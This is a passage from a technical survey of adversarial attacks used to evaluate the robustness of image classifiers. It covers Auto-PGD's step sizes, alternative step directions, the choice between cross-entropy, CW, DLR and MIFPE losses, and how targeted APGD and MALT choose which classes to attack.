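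Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the weakness to repeated projection, which they think cancels the attack's progress, and they consider the problem specific to tabular data scaled in this way. But they treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, when the total is 0.10. The simpler explanation, that the steps are too short to reach the limit, would apply equally to images. They recommend a step of ε divided by the number of steps, which is just enough to reach the limit from the original input if the gradient never changes sign, with no steps to spare for corrections. They did not test APGD, but its first step of 2ε grows with the radius, which rules out this failure.

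### Where a fixed step of 2ε wins

With cross-entropy, APGD was weaker than at least one version of PGD on 11 of the 43 models. The gap was below 0.1 points on five of these and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six, where the strongest attack was always PGD without momentum and with a step of 2ε. With the CW and DLR losses, too, PGD outperformed APGD by more than a point only where 2ε was the best step.

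Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking. If they are right, small steps along the gradient don't help, and it is better to try many distant points. PGD with a step of 2ε in effect does this, because its updates move color values from one limit to the other, so each iteration tries another extreme combination. Croce and Hein call this an "informed random search". APGD starts in a similar way, but it shortens its steps when the loss stops rising steadily, which is the wrong response if the loss is misleading.

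The halving does not seem to be the main cause, though. On five of the six models, just adding momentum to PGD with a step of 2ε produced most of the gap. For example, on Zhang and Xu's model, robust accuracy was 62.52% under PGD without momentum, 68.88% with momentum, and 69.36% under APGD. Momentum leaves many values between their limits, so the search tries fewer extreme combinations. On the sixth model, an MNIST defense by Taghanaki and colleagues, momentum made almost no difference, and APGD did about 3.5 points worse than either version of PGD.

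PGD with a step of 2ε is still not a good substitute for APGD. It was worse than PGD with shorter steps on most of the other models, and even where it did better, it missed many adversarial examples. On Zhang and Xu's model, the full AutoAttack sequence reduced robust accuracy to 36.45%, 26 points lower than the best version of PGD with cross-entropy did. If a 2ε step clearly beats APGD, the evaluator should suspect masked gradients and try other attacks.

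### Changing the direction of the step

APGD changes PGD's step size but keeps its direction, which in ℓ∞ is the sign of the gradient. The sign ignores how strongly the loss depends on each input value. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether the raw gradient would work better. Simply substituting it into PGD didn't help. With the step size tuned for each version, the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after seven steps was 44.54% with raw gradients and 43.19% with signs.

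They blamed the projection. Suppose a value may change by at most 8 levels and a strong gradient pushes the change to 20. PGD clips it to 8, so a weak gradient of −6 at the next step reduces it to 2, and most of the strong gradient's effect is lost. Their method, raw gradient descent (RGD), stores the 20 in a hidden copy and gives the model the clipped value of 8. The next step lowers the hidden value to 14, so the model still receives 8. With RGD, the seven-step result fell to 42.88%, slightly better than with signs.

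RGD's lead was large at first and shrank with more steps, so Yang and colleagues used it for only the first two of APGD's 100 updates. They tested the combination with cross-entropy on 11 models: seven for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 at radius 16/255, twice the usual size, and four for ImageNet at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 0.6 to 3.0 points lower than with ordinary APGD after two updates, and 0 to 0.33 points lower after 100. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. They also tuned RGD's step size for each model, which APGD was meant to make unnecessary.

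Another option is to replace the projection. The Frank–Wolfe method finds the allowed point that would maximize the loss if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way toward it, so it never leaves the allowed set. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared PGD with three forms of this method on three types of model and two datasets. The basic form reduced accuracy the most in every case. The study did not test APGD, and it lists an adaptive step size as a possible improvement, so its results provide little evidence about whether Frank–Wolfe would beat APGD.

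The strongest rival so far borrows from the conjugate gradient method, a classical technique for optimization. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which keeps APGD's step-size rule but drops the momentum. Its direction c combines the current gradient with the previous direction:

cₖ = ∇Lₖ + βₖ · cₖ₋₁

βₖ = ∇Lₖ · (∇Lₖ − ∇Lₖ₋₁) / (cₖ₋₁ · (∇Lₖ₋₁ − ∇Lₖ))

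zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ + αₖ · sign(cₖ))

ACG's weight β depends on how the gradient has changed since the last iteration, whereas APGD's momentum weight is fixed. The method is guaranteed to find the optimum of a simple bowl-shaped function in a limited number of steps if each step has the best possible length, but this guarantee does not extend to deep networks. ACG's practical advantage is a more varied search, in which the points move farther per iteration and the leading wrong class changes more often than with APGD.

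The test compared ACG with APGD on 64 models from RobustBench, using the CW loss and five runs of 100 iterations for each attack. ACG found more adversarial examples on 63 of the models. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, its success rate ranged from 0.21 points lower than APGD's to 1.01 points higher, with a median gain of 0.41. One ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the 64 models, and an iteration took almost the same time in both attacks.

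Yamamura and colleagues later refined ACG into ReACG after noticing that β sometimes reached several hundred. The old direction then outweighed the new gradient, and the search repeated nearly the same move. ReACG recalculates β from normalized gradients when it is too large, and uses retuned checkpoints. On 27 of the 30 RobustBench models they tested, robust accuracy was 0.19 to 0.96 points lower under ReACG than under APGD with the CW loss, and 0.33 to 1.52 points lower with DLR. The gains were most consistent on ImageNet, at 1.1 to 1.5 points with DLR.

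The other three models, all by Bai and colleagues, combine two networks. APGD did better on them in five of the six comparisons, by up to 0.9 points. On most robust models, though, changing the direction appears to gain at least as much as APGD gains over a well-chosen fixed step, although the two sets of experiments used different models. It is less clear how much of the gain from changing direction would remain in a full evaluation, because these experiments compared ACG and ReACG only with APGD, and AutoAttack's other attacks may already find many of the same adversarial examples.

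## Choosing the loss that Auto-PGD maximizes

An attack tries to make the classifier give a wrong answer, but a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one has no useful gradient, because it is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary. Every gradient-based attack therefore maximizes a smoother substitute. The choice of substitute matters more than the step size. Replacing cross-entropy lowered APGD's measured robust accuracy by about five points on average over the 43 models, while the adaptive step size lowered it by one or two.

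### Cross-entropy and its vanishing gradient

A classifier with logits z₁, …, z_K gives class i the probability pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). For correct class y, cross-entropy is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input as

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ = Σ pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

where both sums run over the wrong classes. The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. It shows that the gradient combines one direction for each wrong class, weighted by that class's current probability.

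If the model is very confident, all these weights are tiny. In exact arithmetic this would not matter, because APGD uses only the direction of the gradient. But the smallest positive number in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e^(−103.28). In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) calculate that once the correct logit leads the runner-up by more than about 103, every wrong class's probability rounds to zero, p_y becomes exactly 1, and the gradient is exactly zero. The threshold is a lead of about 17 in half precision and 744 in double precision.

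Single precision causes a milder fault well before the lead reaches 103. At a lead of about 17, p_y rounds to 1 while the other probabilities are still positive. The first term of the gradient, which lowers the correct logit, then disappears, and only the terms that raise the wrong logits remain.

Croce and Hein showed how badly PGD with cross-entropy can fail, using a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran the attack for 100 iterations on 1,000 test images, first on the original model and then with all its logits divided by 10, 100 or 1,000. This division does not change the model's decisions. On the original model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Rescaling the logits was enough to make the attack work.

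According to Yu and Xu, the leads in this model are in the thousands. Dividing a lead of 5,000 by 10 still leaves it far too large, but dividing it by 1,000 reduces it to 5. With cross-entropy, APGD and all six versions of PGD gave the same robust accuracy on the original model, 78.94%, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. The full AutoAttack sequence reduced robust accuracy to 40.22%.

This check is easy to repeat on a new model. The evaluator counts the zeros in the input gradient, divides the logits by a few constants and runs the attack again. If measured accuracy drops, the earlier attack was too weak.

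Maximizing cross-entropy can also make an attack fail when the logits have an ordinary scale because, as the three-class example showed, a higher loss does not always bring the input closer to misclassification.

### The CW and DLR losses

The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, measures the decision directly:

CW = max zᵢ − z_y  (over the wrong classes i)

It is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong. It involves no exponentials, so a large lead does not make its gradient vanish. Croce and Hein had one objection: its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the same margin by another difference of logits:

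DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Replacing every logit z by a · z + b with a > 0 does not change the loss, because the order of the logits stays the same, b cancels in each difference, and a cancels between numerator and denominator. When the model classifies the input correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0.

Suppose the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The following table shows what happens when we multiply the logits by 100.

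| | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 500, 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.862 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0 |
| Weights of the three wrong classes in its gradient | 0.117, 0.016, 0.006 | 0, 0, 0 |
| CW | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct class now leads by 200, which is well past the single-precision limit, so cross-entropy gives the attack no direction at all.

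However, an APGD run with CW is the same on both sets of logits, unless the scale is so extreme that the numbers overflow or underflow. CW's value differs by a factor of 100, but APGD uses only the direction of the gradient and whether the loss has risen, and a constant factor affects neither. DLR's invariance is therefore not much of an advantage in itself. In practice, DLR differs from CW because its denominator varies with the input, which changes the direction of the gradient.

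We can work out how. While the model is right, DLR equals −r, where r = (z_y − z₍₂₎)/(z_y − z₍₃₎). By the quotient rule, its gradient points in the direction

∇z₍₂₎ − (1 − r) · ∇z_y − r · ∇z₍₃₎

The CW gradient is ∇z₍₂₎ − ∇z_y. DLR shifts a fraction r of the weight on lowering the correct logit to lowering the third-largest one. In the example, r is 0.5, so the two get equal weight. As the input approaches the boundary, r goes to 0 and DLR behaves like CW. If the second- and third-largest logits are almost equal, r is close to 1 and DLR puts very little weight on lowering the correct logit.

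### How the three losses compare

The table covers six of the CIFAR-10 defenses on which Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD. For each defense, it lists the lowest robust accuracy that any of the seven attacks reached with each loss, and the result of AutoAttack.

| Defense | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alayrac | 59.86% | 61.13% | 62.03% | 56.03% |
| Hendrycks | 57.00% | 56.20% | 56.96% | 54.92% |
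| Engstrom | 51.52% | 51.94% | 52.65% | 49.25% |
| Atzmon | 78.94% | about 40% | 44.45% | 40.22% |
| Zhang and Xu | 62.52% | 57.87% | 46.72% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang (second model) | 61.03% | 56.71% | 35.15% | 26.93% |

The first three are typical of adversarially trained models, on which the losses differ by a point or two and DLR is often slightly the worst. Defenses like the last two are the reason to prefer DLR. Over all the models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. DLR is therefore the safer choice when the evaluator doesn't know what kind of model is being tested, though it may make an ordinary model look a little more robust than CW would. In ℓ2, the choice of loss made very little difference.

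Croce and Hein also measured how far each attack in AutoAttack could fall behind the best of the four on the same model. For APGD with cross-entropy, the largest shortfall was 89 percentage points, on a model by Pang and colleagues that kept 89.48% accuracy under that attack and 0% under DLR. For APGD with targeted DLR, which aims at several wrong classes in turn, the largest shortfall was just under 12 points. Their results for untargeted DLR with five random restarts imply a slightly larger worst case of 13 points, on a defense by Kim and Wang.

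Cross-entropy has fallen further behind on newer models. Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with DLR on eight WideResNet image classifiers from a 2023 study. In ℓ∞, robust accuracy was 1.9 to 2.1 points lower with DLR than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 4.2 to 4.9 points lower on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have more classes. In ℓ2, the difference was about half a point. They did not test CW.

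### Where DLR falls short

The DLR loss needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit, and the released code fails with an error when there are only two. No other loss that ignores the shift and scale of the logits would solve this, because with two logits it could depend only on which one is larger, and that gives no useful gradient. The CW loss is the natural replacement for two classes. Its gradient then has the same direction as that of cross-entropy but does not vanish when the model is confident.

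The denominator causes a different problem when the top three logits are close together. With logits 5, 4.99 and 4.99, the model is close to misclassifying the input, yet DLR is −0.01/0.01 = −1, its lowest possible value. With logits 5, 3 and 1, the model is much farther from misclassifying it, but DLR is higher, at −0.5. If APGD had visited both points, it would return to the second when it next halved the step size. The loss can therefore steer the search away from points where two wrong classes have logits almost as high as the correct one's. The ratio is undefined when all three logits are equal, so the released code adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator.

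Cross-entropy is still the better choice for randomized models, whose output varies between runs. Maximizing it lowers the probability of the correct class, which makes a misclassification more likely to persist across runs.

### Imbalanced gradients

The CW gradient has two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, showed that one part can outweigh the other and send the attack in the wrong direction. In their one-dimensional example, an input at 0 may move anywhere between −2 and 2, and the model misclassifies it at −2. The correct logit falls steeply toward +2, while the wrong logit rises gently toward −2. The steeper slope dominates the combined gradient, so the attack moves the input to +2, where the model still classifies it correctly.

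They found the same effect in real networks. On four CIFAR-10 defenses, 20 steps of PGD worked better when maximizing only the highest wrong-class logit than when maximizing the full CW loss. On a model with standard adversarial training, the full loss worked better.

A likely cause is label smoothing, which trains the network on a mixture that gives every class some weight instead of on a single correct label. This pushes the logits of the wrong classes toward a common value and flattens their gradients. Ma and colleagues trained the same network adversarially with and without smoothing. Under PGD, smoothing appeared to raise robust accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under the attack they designed for this problem, accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it, so smoothing had not made the network more robust.

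This probably explains DLR's large advantage over CW on some defenses. If smoothing makes the wrong logits nearly equal, r is close to 1, and DLR removes most of the misleading push against the correct logit. The defense by Zhang and Xu, on which DLR beat CW by 11 points, uses label smoothing.

DLR only partly corrects the imbalance. The attack by Ma and colleagues, Margin Decomposition, spends the first 20 of its 100 steps on one part of the CW loss alone, alternating between the two parts from run to run, and the other 80 steps on the full loss. On these CIFAR-10 defenses, it gave the following robust accuracies:

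| Defense | DLR | Margin Decomposition | DLR, targeted | Margin Decomposition, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 52.87% | 45.07% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Zhang and Wang | 51.82% | 42.16% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Kim and Wang | 50.54% | 39.91% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| TRADES | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.53% | 52.51% |

Margin Decomposition's lead over untargeted DLR partly comes from restarts. Using DLR with five random restarts, Croce and Hein had reduced the accuracy of the first three defenses to between 48.4% and 49.4%, which leaves Margin Decomposition 4 to 9 points ahead. Targeted runs remove most of the remaining lead. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, the result changed by at most 0.4 points on any of 17 models. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a serious risk when an evaluation relies on a single untargeted attack, and running the full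 AutoAttack sequence makes that risk small.

### Rescaling the logits at every step

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and repaired its scale. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), divides all the logits by the current lead Δ of the largest over the second-largest before it computes cross-entropy:

MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ, y), with T = 1

The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After the division, the lead is always 1, so a confident model cannot make the gradient vanish. They tested the losses in untargeted PGD with 100 iterations, APGD's momentum and a step that shrinks steadily from 2ε, and compared them with the lowest figures on RobustBench, which come from groups of attacks that use at least 4,900 iterations. These are some of the results in ℓ∞:

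| Model | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09% | 30.74% | 31.13% | 29.35% | 28.86% |
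| Robustness library, ImageNet | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 29.60% | 29.22% |
| Fast adversarial training, MNIST | 86.82% | 86.96% | 87.42% | 86.57% | 82.93% |

On the CIFAR and ImageNet models, MIFPE alone comes within half a point of evaluations that need far more computation, but on MNIST it barely improves on cross-entropy.

Yu and Xu also used MIFPE in APGD. Replacing DLR with MIFPE lowered one model's robust accuracy from 45.90% to 40.49%, and replacing AutoAttack's own losses with it lowered the result from 40.22% to 39.89%. The caption lists the model as TRADES, but the figures match Atzmon and colleagues' model. The only problem there is the scale of the logits, so the figures probably overstate what MIFPE would add on other models.

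The improvement is real, but Yu and Xu's explanation is doubtful for most of these models. They attribute the improvement to rounding errors even where the leads are far too small for underflow. When they attacked the TRADES model in half, single and double precision, ordinary PGD gave nearly the same accuracy each time. They take this as evidence that higher precision doesn't solve the problem. It is also evidence against their explanation, because double precision reduces rounding errors by a factor of several hundred million and should have helped if those errors were the cause.

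A simpler explanation is that rescaling changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes. Suppose the logits are 5, 4.9, 4 and 3, and the first class is correct. The input is close to the boundary with the second class, but that class gets only 64% of the weight in the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. Dividing by the lead of 0.1 turns the logits into 50, 49, 40 and 30, which gives the second class more than 99.9% of the weight. Far from the boundary, MIFPE spreads the weight more widely. This would also explain the large gain on the hypersphere-embedding model, where the leads are all below 1, so ordinary cross-entropy spreads its weight over many classes.

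Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value recomputed at every iteration. While the model classifies the input correctly, this value maximizes the weight on the runner-up's direction relative to the worst-case rounding error. This version, T-MIFPE, lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE on the CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞, and did slightly worse on both ImageNet models. The exact scale evidently matters little as long as it is reasonable. Neither version is safe as the only test. For one CIFAR-10 model trained with the MMA method, robust accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE but 39.76% on RobustBench.

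### Combining and searching for losses

Since no single loss is best on every model, *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposed switching between cross-entropy, CW and DLR within one run. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) used a program to search for new loss formulas. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduced a loss based on the margin between probabilities. It reports that the resulting attack beat every other individual attack it tested, and that a combination built on this attack was stronger and faster than AutoAttack.

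Al-Najjar and Jelasity added a few extra opening steps to their hybrid attack, which starts with cross-entropy and uses DLR in its main loop. In each extra step, the attack pushes the input away from the class that currently ranks tenth. It switches to ordinary DLR once that class stops changing for most images. On their eight WideResNets, a single run of this version left robust accuracy 0.01 to 0.70 points higher than targeted APGD did. On the smaller CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞, it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack.

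## Targeted Auto-PGD

The slower attack in that comparison, APGD-T, runs APGD several times on each image, each time targeting a different wrong class. An untargeted run with the CW or DLR loss pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, but no allowed change to the image may be able to reach that class.

Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The classifier outputs A, the correct class. At position x, the two wrong classes compare with A as follows:

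B's logit − A's logit = −0.3 + 0.2x

C's logit − A's logit = −0.6 − 0.8x

At the original input, B's logit is closer to A's than C's is. But the boundary with B lies at 1.5, outside the allowed range, while the boundary with C lies inside it, at −0.75. The CW loss is the larger of the two differences, which is B's everywhere to the right of −0.3. An attack that starts in that region moves to 1 and stays there, although the classifier still outputs A. APGD's long first step only makes it reach 1 sooner. With uniformly random starting points, 65% of untargeted runs fail in this way, and five runs in a row all fail about 12% of the time. Two targeted runs, one toward each class, are enough. The run toward B fails, but the run toward C reaches −1, past the boundary with C, from any starting point.

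Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used a similar example to motivate MultiTargeted, an earlier attack built on the same idea. They proved that for a linear classifier and a convex allowed set, one run per wrong class always finds an adversarial example if there is one. This is because each logit difference is linear, so gradient ascent reaches its highest allowed value from any starting point. But the CW loss is the maximum of these differences and can have several separate peaks.

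They also generated a million random three-class linear classifiers. When an adversarial example existed, untargeted PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, but this fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Untargeted attacks therefore fail most often when few wrong classes are reachable, which is usually the case for a robust model. These results aren't guaranteed to hold for deep networks, but adversarially trained networks tend to behave almost linearly near their training examples, so Gowal and colleagues expected targeted attacks to keep their advantage.

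### Any error counts

In APGD-T, "targeted" refers only to the class the attack optimizes toward. If a run targeting class B ends with the classifier predicting another wrong class, C, the attack has still succeeded. Robust accuracy therefore means the same as it does for an untargeted attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) stresses that RobustBench scores also refer to the untargeted threat model.

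Some evaluations require the attack to reach one particular class. *AGFT* (2026), which concerns vision-language models, includes attacks toward a random class or toward the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Reaching a specific class is harder than causing any error, so these evaluations can make a model look more robust and can change how models rank. Xie and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks, one with extra denoising blocks, and found the denoising network more robust when the attack had to reach a random class. Gowal and colleagues attacked both networks with MultiTargeted, counting any error as a success, and found them about equally robust.

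### How the runs proceed

APGD-T computes the logits of the unmodified image and selects the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. It then runs 100 iterations of APGD toward the first of these. Any image that the model misclassifies at some point in the run counts as broken and is not attacked again. The remaining images go on to the second target, then the third, up to the ninth, so an image that the model never misclassifies goes through 900 iterations. The AutoAttack project page lists this attack as "targeted APGD-DLR".

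In the Torchattacks code, each run keeps the same target class throughout, even if other classes come to score higher, and starts from a new random point. Nine targeted runs are therefore also nine random restarts.

The library again defaults to 10 iterations per run. The attack targets every wrong class, and it takes the number of classes from a setting that defaults to 10. On CIFAR-100, this default gives nine targets, as in AutoAttack, while changing the setting to the true number of classes gives 99.

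### The targeted DLR loss

A targeted run needs a loss that rises as the target class t gains on the correct class. The obvious choice is to keep the DLR formula and replace the highest wrong logit with the target's. This fails when the target ranks third. While the model is right, the correct logit is the largest, so the loss would be

−(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) = −1

It would have this value at every point where the ranking holds, and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore changed the denominator:

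DLRₜ = −(z_y − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

For the earlier logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the old denominator is 5 − 1 = 4 and the new one is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

| Target | Gap to the correct logit | Loss with the old denominator | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Third class | 4 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| Fourth class | 5 | −1.25 | −1.11 |

If the attack now raises the third logit from 1 to 2 and leaves the others alone, the old loss stays at −3/3 = −1. The targeted DLR loss rises to −3/4 = −0.75, so it reflects APGD's progress. Shifting or rescaling the logits still doesn't change the new loss.

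The new denominator has an odd side effect. Write s for the loss without its minus sign. While the model is right, the quotient rule gives the gradient the direction

∇zₜ − (1 − s) · ∇z_y − (s/2) · (∇z₍₃₎ + ∇z₍₄₎)

For the second class, s is 0.44, and a little over half of the downward push falls on the correct logit. For the fourth class, s is 1.11, so the middle term changes sign and the step slightly raises the correct logit along with the target's. At the original input, this happens for seven of the nine default targets, those whose logits rank below third. The attack first raises such a target's logit above the others ranked just ahead of it. Once the target ranks third, s is below 1 and the loss begins to push the correct logit down.

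MultiTargeted avoids this problem because its loss is the difference zₜ − z_y. This loss is also the natural choice for three-class models, where the targeted DLR loss is undefined because it requires at least four logits.

Targeted cross-entropy, which maximizes the logarithm of the target's probability, is another option. Its gradient is

∇ log pₜ = Σ pᵢ · ∇(zₜ − zᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other classes. If the model is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the gradient is nearly ∇(zₜ − z_y), so it does not vanish as the untargeted version does. If the model is less sure, part of the push goes into lowering other wrong classes. That makes sense for an attack that must produce the target, but it is wasted when any error counts. Torchattacks offers APGD-T only with the targeted DLR loss.

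### Nine targets against five restarts

Croce and Hein compared APGD-T with untargeted APGD on 45 models. Both used the DLR loss and 100 iterations per run, with nine targets in one case and five random restarts in the other. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack gave the lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models. The improvement ranged from 0.44 to 12.48 points, with a median over the 36 models of 2.5. These are some of the results in ℓ∞:

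| Model | Five untargeted runs | Nine targeted runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% | −12.48 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 49.40% | 37.54% | −11.86 |
| Ding (MMA), CIFAR-10 | 50.26% | 41.74% | −8.52 |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 52.65% | 49.32% | −3.33 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% | −1.75 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 54.04% | 53.10% | −0.94 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 31.27% | 32.34% | +1.07 |
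| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100 | 31.66% | 28.48% | −3.18 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% | −4.3 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% | +0.82 |
| Jang, MNIST | 92.15% | 93.56% | +1.41 |

The three largest gains, all between 11 and 13 points, came on the defenses by Kim and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Zhang and Wang, where Ma and colleagues had found imbalanced gradients. This is probably because the wrong logits of such models are nearly equal, so the leading wrong class keeps changing and an untargeted attack changes direction with it. Fixing the target prevents this. The one exception outside MNIST, by Xiao and colleagues, is a discontinuous classifier, whose gradients are unreliable for any version of APGD.

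The comparison isn't quite fair, because nine runs take more computation than five. Gowal and colleagues had already run a more even test, with the same number of gradient steps for each attack. They also tuned the untargeted PGD separately for each model but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, which favored PGD. With 180,000 steps per image, PGD lowered the TRADES model's accuracy to 53.70% and MultiTargeted lowered it to 53.07%. On a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 44.51% and 44.05%.

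Adding restarts to PGD had stopped helping well before that point. On three of the four CIFAR-10 models tested, MultiTargeted was clearly stronger than PGD with the same budget, even when it tried only the two highest-ranked classes. So the extra runs may explain part of the gain that Croce and Hein measured, but most of it probably comes from targeting specific classes.

On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine models, by 0.09 to 1.41 points, stronger on two and tied on one. The even test gave a similar result, with 88.21% for PGD and 88.43% for MultiTargeted on Mądry and colleagues' model.

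Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the model's nonlinearity. They collected gradients at a hundred random points around each of ten test images and found that this MNIST model was far less linear than a smaller one they had trained. Where a model is highly nonlinear, a run toward the best target class can still get stuck at a poor local maximum, so adding starting points helps more than adding targets. MultiTargeted did better on the smaller, more linear MNIST model. Croce and Hein still used the targeted attack for MNIST because another attack in AutoAttack is stronger than both versions on that dataset.

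### What APGD-T shares with MultiTargeted

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) was an early paper to use MultiTargeted. Its strongest CIFAR-10 model had 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted ran 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points for each wrong class, a total of 36,000 steps for an image that the model still classified correctly after every attempt. APGD-T later lowered the same model's accuracy to 56.27%, using 900 steps for such an image.

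The TRADES model shows the same pattern. APGD-T reduced its robust accuracy to 53.10%, within 0.03 points of MultiTargeted's result, with one two-hundredth of the steps. The comparison can't show which part of APGD-T explains its result, because the two attacks differ in several ways. For example, MultiTargeted uses the general-purpose optimizer Adam, with a step size that falls from 0.1 to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters of it. The comparison does suggest that the odd behavior of the targeted DLR loss for low-ranked targets barely weakens the attack, and that far more steps add little once the attack has targeted every wrong class.

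Gowal and colleagues also tried alternating between targeted runs and runs with the CW loss. This improved on MultiTargeted by 0.07 points on MNIST and by at most 0.02 points on the two CIFAR-10 models, but took about 11% more computation.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, combined MultiTargeted with parts of AutoAttack. Their sequence runs APGD with cross-entropy and then with untargeted DLR, each with five restarts of 100 steps, followed by MultiTargeted with ten restarts of 200 steps. On two CIFAR-10 models, it gave robust accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% for AutoAttack. The differences amount to four and six images out of 10,000. Two quite different sequences thus agree almost exactly, as long as each includes targeted runs, although neither model is one of the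 difficult defenses.

### Choosing nine classes out of 999

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class, so the ranking only decides the order in which the attack tries them. On CIFAR-100 they cover 9 of 99 wrong classes, and on ImageNet 9 of 999. An image could therefore survive APGD-T because the attack never targeted the one class it is vulnerable to.

The class with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach, as B showed in the one-dimensional example. What matters is how large the gap is and how fast it closes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the targets by the ratio of the two:

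(z_y − zₜ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zₜ‖

Targets are ordered by the logit gap divided by the length of the gradient difference, smallest first. For a linear classifier and the ℓ2 norm, this ratio is exactly the distance to the boundary with class t. Suppose the correct class has logit 5, and the three wrong classes have logits 3, 1 and 0 and gradient differences of length 2, 8 and 5. The distances are then 2/2 = 1, 4/8 = 0.5 and 5/5 = 1, so the second wrong class is the nearest, although the first has a higher logit.

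Their method, MALT, computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD toward the best nine. The ranking takes about 100 extra backward passes per image, while the nine runs take up to 1,800 forward and backward passes. Melamed and colleagues show ImageNet images on which the full AutoAttack sequence failed and MALT succeeded. The successful target class ranked 18th by logit for one image and 52nd for another.

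Such images are rare. On five robust ImageNet models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack had broken and one to three more out of 5,000, which lowered the models' robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points. On four CIFAR-100 models, it broke at most seven more images out of 10,000. Ranking all 999 wrong classes instead of the top 100 on one ImageNet model did not change the result.

Melamed and colleagues also report that MALT runs about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet. It is faster because it leaves out AutoAttack's other attacks, and it takes slightly longer than APGD-T alone. Their ratio may not be the best one for these tests, because they attacked the models in ℓ∞, where the distance to a linear boundary is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

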